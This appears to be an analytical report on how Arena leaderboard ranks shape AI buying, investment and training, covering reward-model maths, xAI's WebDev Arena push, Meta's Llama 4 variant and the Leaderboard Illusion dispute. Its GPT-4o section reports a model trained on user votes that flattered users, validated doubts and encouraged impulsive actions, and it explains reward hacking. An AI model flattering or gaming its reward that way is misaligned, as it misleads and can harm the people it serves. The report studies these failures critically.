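The 11% probably understates how open companies are to a newcomer, because they can add a supplier without dropping one. By January 2026, 81% of the large companies in a16z's survey were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, 81% expected to rely on two or more suppliers in 2026. Dataiku, which reported that survey, sells software for building AI systems and so benefits if companies mix models. A high rank could lead such a company to try a model long before signing a large contract for it.

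Established suppliers have other advantages that rankings don't measure. In the January survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers' products where these existed, citing trust, fit with their existing systems and simpler purchasing. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chat assistant among them. In the 2025 survey, one customer said Gemini appealed because of its price and because the company already used Google for everything from office software to databases. Many of the information officers had bought ChatGPT because their employees already knew and liked it.

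DeepSeek's R1 model was one of the most discussed releases of early 2025, but Menlo Ventures estimated that DeepSeek had 1% of corporate use by that summer. In a16z's survey, 3% of companies had a DeepSeek model in production, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3. Menlo pointed to companies' reluctance to send data through Chinese firms' APIs and the difficulty of running open models themselves. According to a16z, startups were more willing to use DeepSeek, which suggests that large companies' rules and worries held it back more than any doubts about its scores.

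Consumers also stay with products they know, at least for a while. In late 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, put its share of AI assistant use at around 70%, although Gemini 3 had beaten it on several tests, according to Search Engine Journal. Turley had an incentive to choose a flattering figure. A share built up over three years is also weak evidence of where new users are going, which may be why OpenAI's management responded to Gemini 3 with an internal "code red".

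### What investors hear

Executives evidently believe investors want to know about rankings. On Alphabet's earnings call in April 2025, Sundar Pichai told analysts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had entered Arena in first place by a wide margin. Analysts heard about the company's sales, profits and spending on the same call, so nobody can tell from the share price afterwards how much the rank alone mattered to them.

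Venture capital firms quote ranks as well. Menlo's partners praise Anthropic, which they partly own, for its 18 months at the top of the coding rankings. In January 2026, a16z's partners wrote of a market "where current perception can drive future reality". Each firm benefits if customers, recruits and other investors think the company it backed is winning. This is good evidence that investors use ranks to promote companies they have already backed. It doesn't show whether ranks persuaded them to invest, and they had access to information the public doesn't see, such as revenue and customer lists.

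Economists often measure the effect of news by comparing a company's share price just before and just after it, and subtracting the movement of the whole market. This method can't easily isolate the effect of a model's scores, because the model, its price, its scores and the publicity all arrive on the same day. A code-named preview on Arena may also have given traders a hint weeks earlier.

The most dramatic case has the same weakness. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors reacted to news about DeepSeek. The test scores of DeepSeek's R1 model mattered because they put it close to OpenAI's best models, but DeepSeek had published them a week earlier. Investors were alarmed mainly by the low reported cost of training, which suggested that AI companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. High scores at the usual cost would have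 given them little reason to sell Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek's app had also just reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

### When the rules name a score

Funding sometimes depends partly on benchmark scores by rule. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete for state support, including computing power, to build a national AI model. It asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In the first elimination round, in January 2026, benchmark results counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgement for 35 and users' judgement for 25.

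Those benchmark points directly affected which teams kept the government's support, so the contest is much clearer evidence than any survey of buyers. But the points came from tests chosen for the contest, and a high place on Arena or another public list would not have earned a team any points. Good scores were also not enough to keep a team in the contest. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, because its model used components from a Chinese model and so failed the requirement that the work be independent.

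Prediction markets let people bet directly on public rankings. In 2025 Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, offered contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a given month. The winner was the company with the highest score on Arena's text table at a fixed time. A share in a company paid $1 if that company won and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents meant that traders put its chance of winning at roughly 70%.

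The margin of error doesn't affect how such a bet pays out, so even when the top two companies are statistically tied, one group of traders collects the full dollar and the other loses its stake. Traders with a lot of money on a close race have a motive to vote on Arena themselves, and Sadeghi and colleagues cite research showing that organised voting can shift its rankings. The ranked companies don't receive the winnings, so these bets give them no direct reason to train for a higher score.

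## How does a rank become a training decision?

AI developers want a high rank because it can bring publicity, customers and investment, and this can affect how they train models in at least five ways. Leaders can make a rank a goal. Staff can collect training prompts that resemble those used in the ranking. They can fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers, which is the kind of data Arena collects. They can train several variants and release the one that scores best, or build a separate variant for the ranking and release something else.

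Most of these are also ordinary ways to make a better product, so finding one at a company doesn't prove that the company was trying to raise its rank. We would also need to know what the people involved intended, and the evidence for that comes mostly from leaked memos and employees who spoke anonymously.

### A rank as a goal

In early December 2025, after the success of Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent his staff a "code red" memo. The Wall Street Journal obtained details of the memo and reported them in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The company's first priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers ChatGPT's users prefer. Altman added an example in brackets: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

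Altman may have wanted first place for its own sake, since Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on Arena. He may also have wanted answers that people like, and used the rank to check progress. Either way, an engineer deciding what to do next would count a training method that raises the Arena score as a success.

A team working towards a public rank needs a number it can follow from week to week. OpenAI already had one, the "win rate", which it calculates by showing people two answers and recording which they prefer. Schechner and colleagues note that Arena's test is similar. A team could therefore pursue a public rank for months while looking only at its internal win rate.

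Leaderboard goals can also influence staff through promotions. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, has complained that researchers are promoted for climbing leaderboards rather than for making better models, according to the podcast summary *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), he said that the industry was optimizing its models for "the types of people who buy tabloids at a grocery store". Chen talks to many developers and may well be right, but he sells them carefully made training data, which is worth more to a company that distrusts public votes.

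### Practising on similar tasks

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had used contractors to try to raise Grok above Anthropic's Claude on WebDev Arena, Arena's web-development section. According to the certification company AI CERTs, the contractors worked through Scale AI's Outlier platform and allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the section's tasks. Critics called this "hillclimbing", which here means improving a model step by step against one particular test.

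Grok was far behind the leader. In early 2025, Vichare and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet first in the section with a score of 1363 and an early version of Grok 3 fourth with 1147. A 216-point gap means Claude should win about 78% of the votes between the two.

Training Grok specifically on the most popular requests would not have closed that gap. The five most common ones, which included a copy of WhatsApp and a game of chess, accounted for only about 16% of the recorded votes. If Grok had learned to win every one of those contests against Claude and still won 22% of the rest, its share would have risen only to about 34%. To overtake Claude, xAI had to make Grok better at building web pages in general, or at least the kind that visitors like at first sight.

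Arena's chief executive defended the project, arguing that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. This is partly fair, because customers want web pages too, and a developer that finds its model weak at them ought to collect examples. But visitors to WebDev Arena try out a finished page and rarely have to maintain its code, so training aimed at winning their votes could improve a page's looks more than its code. Comparing Grok's gain on WebDev Arena with its gain on web projects that programmers had to keep using would help show whether this happened. The contractors' instructions don't show that, nor do they show how much of the contractors' work xAI used in training or whether it changed Grok's rank.

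Google had disclosed a milder version of the practice in *Gemma 2* (2024). It trained its open-weight Gemma 2 models on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations released by Arena's founders, but left out the original answers. A larger Google model wrote most of the new ones. The models were therefore trained on the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask.

The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 1218 on Arena, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is more than twice its size and scored 1206. At least part of the improvement carried over to other tests. Google had people hold longer conversations with its models, following 500 scenarios that it had kept out of training, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The older Gemma 1.1, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 3.32, while the new model with only 2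 billion averaged 3.64. Google had changed much else about the training, so the prompts may explain little of the improvement. But we would not expect these higher ratings if Google had only taught the models to do well on Arena.

### Fitting a reward model to votes

Prompts determine what a model practises on, but a reward model influences the finished model's behaviour more directly because it determines which answers count as good.

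The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and produces a number, r. In the classic method, the developer takes many pairs of answers between which people have chosen, and adjusts the reward model until this loss, added up over all the pairs, is as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between the two numbers into the probability that people will choose the first answer. If the reward model gives both answers the same number, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 if it is one point behind, in which case training makes a large correction to the reward model.

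This is the Bradley–Terry model again. Arena's version uses 10 and 400 in place of e and 1, which only changes the units, so one point of reward equals about 174 points of Arena score. Minimizing the total loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is also how Arena finds its scores. But Arena scores each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer, including answers that nobody has voted on.

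A developer can use the reward model as a stand-in for a crowd of voters when training the main model. Suppose the main model starts level with a rival, and training raises the reward for its answers by half a point on every prompt. If the reward model predicts voters correctly, the main model should now win 62% of the votes against that rival, and Arena should place it 87 points ahead, even if nobody at the company has mentioned Arena.

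The prediction can fail because Arena's visitors may ask different questions or have different tastes than the people who supplied the choices. It can also fail because the main model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can produce a model they would not want. The loss depends on which answer people preferred, not on why. If two answers are equally accurate and 60% of people choose the one that compliments the user, the loss is smallest when that answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. The reward model therefore learns to add 0.41 points for a compliment.

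The trained model will usually pay compliments far more often than the roughly 60% of the time that voters prefer them, because training pushes it toward the answer with the highest reward. Developers commonly limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. The ideal result of such training multiplies the starting odds of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the compliment's odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. Unless another training signal opposes the compliments, a model that began by complimenting users half the time would end up doing it 98% of the time.

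### Who trains on votes?

NVIDIA has described training some of its open models on Arena votes. Part of the data for the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) came from the commercially usable portion of a set of about 140,000 comparisons that Arena had released. NVIDIA trained a "generative" reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers in writing before it scores them, because several studies had found this type harder to fool. The model rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, then indicates which is better on a scale from 1 to 6. NVIDIA penalized it for the distance between its ratings and people's. This differs from the classic loss, but it still trains the reward model to predict what people prefer.

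The main model then wrote 16 answers to every prompt. Judging every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16. The responses grew longer during training, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. NVIDIA added rewards for brevity and cut the length by 30% without losing accuracy.

NVIDIA's researchers reused the same vote data in March for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), released in April, they added newer human choices and gave the reward model a larger part in training. They used it alongside the coding and reasoning tasks, and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences. *CHARM* (2025) studies using Arena's scores, as well as its votes, to correct reward models.

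NVIDIA's reports show that votes from a public ranking shape some models, but not that NVIDIA wanted a high rank. Real users' choices are expensive to collect, and Arena released these for free, which is reason enough to use them. The developers of the leading closed models publish much less about their training data, so the companies that say they use Arena's votes are mostly the more open ones.

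A developer can also train for votes without paying attention to Arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team behind Beam, a language model, built its own "arena". Every two weeks, the latest version of Beam and comparable outside models answered 200–300 prompts, and people rated the answers for overall quality and for qualities such as clarity, tone and focus. The team used these ratings to calibrate both the arena's automatic judge and the reward model that trained Beam. It dropped the 2.6% of training prompts for which no available answer was both accurate and up to date.

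Beam's score in this arena rose steadily, but the judge and the reward model had been trained on the same people's judgements. If those people overlooked some kind of error, training could make it more common while the in-house score still rose. A developer that ignores public rankings therefore still faces the problems of training on preferences. A public ranking at least draws its votes from people the developer didn't choose.

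### Choosing a variant

Choosing which model to release can tailor a developer's models to a ranking even if their training uses no votes. A developer might train ten variants for ordinary reasons and release the one that Arena's voters like best. If the next model starts from the winner's data and settings, the models can move closer to those voters' tastes with each release.

xAI combined training and testing of this kind for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models as judges. For two weeks it quietly gave early versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons with the old model. Users preferred Grok 4.1 in 64.78% of these, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). On Arena's scale that would be a lead of 106 points.

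xAI also entered the model on Arena under the code names "quasarflux" and "tensor". The version that reasons before answering came first with 1483, and the faster version came second with 1465. Grok 4 was in 33rd place. xAI presented these ranks as a result, not as the aim of the training, and its own test makes that believable. If nearly two in three of xAI's users prefer a new model, then Arena's visitors will probably like it too.

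But both tests asked people to choose between answers they had just read, so they are not independent evidence that Grok 4.1 was better in every respect. An error that few people noticed would have had little effect on either result. xAI measured factual errors separately and reported that Grok 4.1 made fewer of them when it could search the web.

A developer can also submit one model to a ranking and release another. Meta did this with Llama 4 in April 2025, when it entered what Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Entering a separate variant misleads people who read the ranking, but it doesn't necessarily change the model they use. If the developer releases the variant that won the votes, the ranking represents the product more accurately but also influences it more.

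### GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and it topped Arena with record scores. OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. The company distilled these preferences into a training signal, using a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that, before the release, the versions that relied most on this method had improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on Arena, where it did much better than the company had expected.

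We would expect that pattern from the mathematics of reward models. OpenAI had trained the model to write answers that people choose, and Arena measures how often people choose its answers. The gain may still have been useful. Someone who wants help with an email benefits from a clearer and friendlier draft, even though no science test would measure that improvement. But scores on OpenAI's internal tests hardly changed, so they gave the company no assurance that the model had become more accurate.

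Some employees warned that heavy use of these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because users liked the results. One person who worked on the model said that a developer could build users' preferences into its training method and "max out the score".

For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers made many variants with slightly different recipes. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among them. The company used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, then tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. The users preferred the answers of a variant known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off" because it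 was too eager to keep a conversation going and to praise the user.

OpenAI released HH anyway, and a week later it explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model had done well on standard tests, and trial users had liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked a release, and its only evidence against releasing the model was the impressions of some expert testers. It followed the users' preference, and later called this "the wrong call".

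The decision was understandable at the time. The AI newsletter Interconnects, commenting on the episode, points out that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, and that relying on a tester's impression feels risky. But the numbers OpenAI trusted all had the same flaw. If users enjoy flattery, training on their feedback makes a model more flattering, and they will favour that model in a trial that asks which one they prefer.

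OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update also made the model more likely to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

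In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it said that it had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

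Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, user feedback adds 0.3, and training uses a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.10 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.02 |
| 30% | 70% | +0.06 |

Raising the weight on feedback from 50% to 60% still leaves a small penalty on flattery, so the change passes when tested on its own. A second increase of the same size turns the penalty into a reward, and training then starts to push the model toward flattery.

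Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Over the following months, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and OpenAI maintains that it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

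OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August. It flattered people less, and many users disliked its colder tone. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When the company announced in early 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

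Altman's memo of December 2025 asked staff to make more use of user feedback, the kind of data that had helped make ChatGPT too agreeable in April. He believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's practice was to "carefully balance user feedback with expert review", and that this could make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

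### How much did Arena matter at OpenAI?

OpenAI wanted to raise ChatGPT's daily users as well as its public ranking, so the ranking alone may not explain what went wrong with the model. The company tracked how many daily users GPT-4o added, displayed the figures on internal dashboards and celebrated them at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model described the effect of training on user signals as a "wow" bump. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. In an October memo, the head of ChatGPT set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

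The documented reasons for releasing HH also do not include Arena. OpenAI chose that variant based on its own users' preferences and habits, and did not mention a public ranking in either of its two explanations. The new reward signal came from buttons in ChatGPT, not from Arena's votes. Without Arena, OpenAI would still have had millions of comparisons a day from its own product and a strong commercial reason to train on them.

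The ranking probably mattered more in 2024. Internal tests gave little reason to think that training on users' choices had made GPT-4o more capable, but users of Arena, an outside site, then preferred it by a surprising margin. A result like that can settle an argument inside a company, especially one whose staff followed Arena closely. Yet the Wall Street Journal attributes the engineers' continued use of the method to GPT-4o's success with users in general, which includes both Arena and ChatGPT. Arena may only have confirmed a choice that growth in daily use would have justified anyway.

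Arena rank and return visits to ChatGPT can be separated as goals only when they would lead to different choices. If OpenAI had once released a variant that did better on Arena instead of one that brought more people back to ChatGPT, the rank would clearly have been a goal in its own right. The published accounts describe no such choice.

OpenAI's later behaviour is weaker evidence. In 2026, the company planned to shift its attention from consumers to coding tools and business customers, according to Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*. Ranking first for everyday chat matters less to a developer that sells to such customers. By November 2026, OpenAI was doing much better on the Intelligence Index than on Arena's text table. This may be because it cared about its Arena rank mostly while it was competing for the people who vote there, or because rivals had become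 better at conversation.

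## What was the dispute over Llama 4 and private testing about?

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of Maverick immediately ranked second on Arena. Users soon found that this was not the version they could download. Later that month, a group of researchers accused Arena of letting Meta and a few other large companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked best. Arena rejected most of the charges, and the two sides' estimates of how much such testing helps differed widely.

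### Two versions of Maverick

Meta did mention two versions in its announcement. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that Maverick offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted by Willison (2025). The sentence combined a claim about one model's cost with another model's score, so a reader could easily take them for the same model.

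The score put Maverick above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that the Arena entry was a version "optimized for conversationality", not the one Meta had released. Others had already wondered why the model they were using seemed so much weaker than its rank suggested.

On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. Arena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way Arena expected, and that it would add the downloadable version to the ranking (Willison reproduces the statement). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's published answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models', with frequent emoticons. With style control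 on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore explain some of its appeal but probably not all, since style control doesn't correct for a friendly tone.

The downloadable version entered the ranking a few days later in 32nd place with a score of 1273, 144 points below the experimental version. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the experimental version should therefore win about 70% of the votes between the two (1/(1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70). For comparison, only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text table in November 2026. Each score can vary by ten points or so by chance, which is too little to explain the gap between the two versions.

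The rank of 32 doesn't prove the released model was bad. The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list, and that many of the gaps were tiny. On the composite index described in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at the time. Artificial Analysis scored it at 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3. A few days later, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick's score by one point and Scout's from 36 to 43. The models did worst on a test of understanding long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1%, and Scout, which Meta had advertised for texts of up to 10 million tokens, 15.6%.

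### What Meta denied

Some critics alleged that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on the services that ran the models, which needed several days to set them up properly.

He denied contamination, which is a separate issue from the Arena entry, because a company can tune a variant to please Arena's visitors without ever seeing a test question. Setup problems might explain some poor answers in the first week, but they don't explain why Meta entered one model and released another.

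In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team, and he had left to start a company based on a different approach to AI, so he was neither a close nor a neutral witness. But his account fits what Meta had already admitted about Arena and suggests the practice extended to other benchmarks. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

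Meta set up a new division, Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025. The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out nine months later and ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. *Life After Llama* reports that it was closed, unlike the Llama models. Meta might have reorganised after a disappointing release even if nobody had noticed the second Maverick. LeCun's remark is the main evidence that the handling of the test results contributed to the reorganisation.

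### A complaint from a competitor

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the wider accusation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the 13 authors worked at the language model developer Cohere or its research lab. Cohere enters its models on Arena and competes with the companies the paper criticises, which the paper discloses. According to the paper, the study began in late 2024, when the team noticed that Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in few contests. When they asked Arena why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once.

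Arena also had an interest in the outcome, since its reputation depended on people believing its rankings were fair. Neither side's account can be taken on trust, but both published enough numbers for readers to check many of their claims.

The researchers combined records of about 2 million contests and examined 243 models from 42 developers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so these records did not include the hidden variants. To find them, the team had a program visit the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. It asked both anonymous models "Who are you?" and recorded the answers. A model called "kronus", for example, replied 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. To further avoid affecting the rankings, the program then asked a question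 so easy that both models should get it right, and voted for a tie.

From 5,864 contests, the team counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main ranking, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the image ranking, for a total of 43. The team found none from academic labs. The period included the run-up to Llama 4, so the counts probably make Meta look unusual compared with companies that had no big launch that spring.

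A model's own statement about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of Arena's experimental models gave their name as ChatGPT, and a model that another company had built on Llama might well name Meta as its maker. The researchers could not identify 14 other variants. Still, Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and it did not dispute the figure of 27 in its point-by-point reply to the paper.

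The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, and refers to a provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". This suggests that Meta chose its highest scorer. It may have, but the researchers documented only the testing and inferred this choice, since they never saw the private scores.

Singh and colleagues also inferred that private testing began before the period their data covers. Google had a new model in first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took the lead on 20 November, and Google regained it with another model a day later. They argue that a company is unlikely to top the list twice in a week unless it is testing several variants in parallel. But Google could have produced the same sequence if it had several finished versions ready to release, even if it didn't choose them by their Arena scores.

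### Was private testing a secret privilege?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a handful of preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more variants because they made more models. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

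The last point is weaker than it looks, because Cohere entered private variants that spring to measure the effect of private testing and, according to the paper, had never entered any before. The nine tests show that Cohere could get access once it knew to ask, but they are little evidence of whether smaller developers knew.

In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, and Arena's policy now does. The earlier version presumably didn't. Arena had disclosed that it tested unreleased models, but a developer reading the rules in 2024 could have missed that it was allowed to enter 27 at once. Private testing was common by then. LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and some 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

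Arena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This claim seems to conflict with its listing of the experimental Maverick, which Meta had not released.

### Who received the data?

Arena's visitors supply prompts as well as votes, and developers can use both in training. A company that runs its own model and connects it to Arena sees every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data from that model's contests. Developers therefore get more data when their models appear more often and with each variant they add. When Cohere increased its private variants from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

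Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models classed as fully open source, with licences that allow almost any use, received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what "open" means. LMArena counted every model whose files people can download, including Llama and Gemma. The paper splits these models into two categories, which add up to 38.6%, about two percentage points below LMArena's figure. By this broader definition, all the open models together have almost the same share as OpenAI and Google combined, at 39.6%.

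The paper also compares how often different companies' models appeared. An OpenAI model and a Google model each took part in 34% of the sampled contests on their busiest days, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. These figures are rough. OpenAI's comes from 34 contests out of 100, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 43%. Using each company's highest day also exaggerates the rates, just as picking the best of several scores does. Neither problem could produce a tenfold gap if the companies had been treated equally.

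Arena didn't deny the gap. It replied that its stated policy is to show the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use. New models also get extra contests, and OpenAI's 34% came the day after GPT-4.5 was released. These practices make sense for a chat site, but they also give the developers already at the top the most data to help them get there again.

A developer could gain votes on Arena by training on last month's prompts, because some of them recur. Among nearly 200,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Suppose a developer's model is level with a rival, and training lets it win every vote on repeated prompts. If those make up 9% of the votes and it still wins half of the rest, its share rises to 54.5%, a lead of 31 rating points. The real gain from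 repeated prompts would be smaller, because no developer could win every one of those votes. Most of the value of the data must therefore come from learning what Arena's visitors ask and like in general.

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed that Arena release all its data to everyone. This would end unequal access to it, and Dominguez-Olmedo thought it would also force people to ask whether they really care who is at the top.

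### The ArenaHard experiment

To measure how much Arena data can help, the Cohere team trained three copies of a small model with 7 billion parameters for 1,300 steps each. Arena data made up none of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and tasks in several languages.

The team tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one. The last column shows the win rates converted into gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula.

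| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU | Gap to Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% | −205 points |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% | −51 points |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% | −1 point |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Most of that gain came from raising Arena data's share of the training data from zero to 30%. A developer could therefore benefit from Arena's prompts without devoting most of its training to them.

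LMArena objected that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which could learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on prompts from Arena, but the 205 points shouldn't be read as a forecast of an Arena score.

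The paper treats the flat results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a model gets from its earlier training on bulk text, and brief training on chat prompts would hardly change that. The results show that the Arena data added little knowledge. To test whether it made the model better at conversation in general, the team would have needed prompts from another chat service.

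### Models that disappeared

Arena also stopped showing many older models. Its code listed 47 of the 243 as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and called these "silently deprecated". Because the two numbers add up to more than 243, at least nine of the 205 must have been on the official list, which leaves at most 196 that were retired without being listed. Open models were more likely to disappear, at 88% or 89% depending on the kind of licence, against 80% of closed ones.

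This affects the remaining models' scores because a Bradley–Terry score is calculated from old contests as well as new ones. Suppose model B beats model D 90% of the time at one kind of task but only 20% of the time at another. If visitors mostly bring the first kind and D is removed before they switch to the second, B's early wins still count toward its score, but B is no longer compared with D on the tasks where D is stronger. In the researchers' simulation of four models, removing D halfway through changed the whole order.

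The simulation used invented models with very uneven abilities, so it shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorted Arena's. Visitors' prompts did change, though, with the share in Russian growing from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Arena accepted part of this criticism and promised to explain its retirement rules more clearly and to mark retired models.

### Two copies of the same model

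In March 2025 the Cohere team entered Aya-Vision-8B on Arena twice, without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers concluded that a developer can gain places just by entering a model twice and keeping the better score.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. Two identical copies would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who always publishes the higher of the two scores will gain about 6 points on average, which can raise a model several places where scores are close together.

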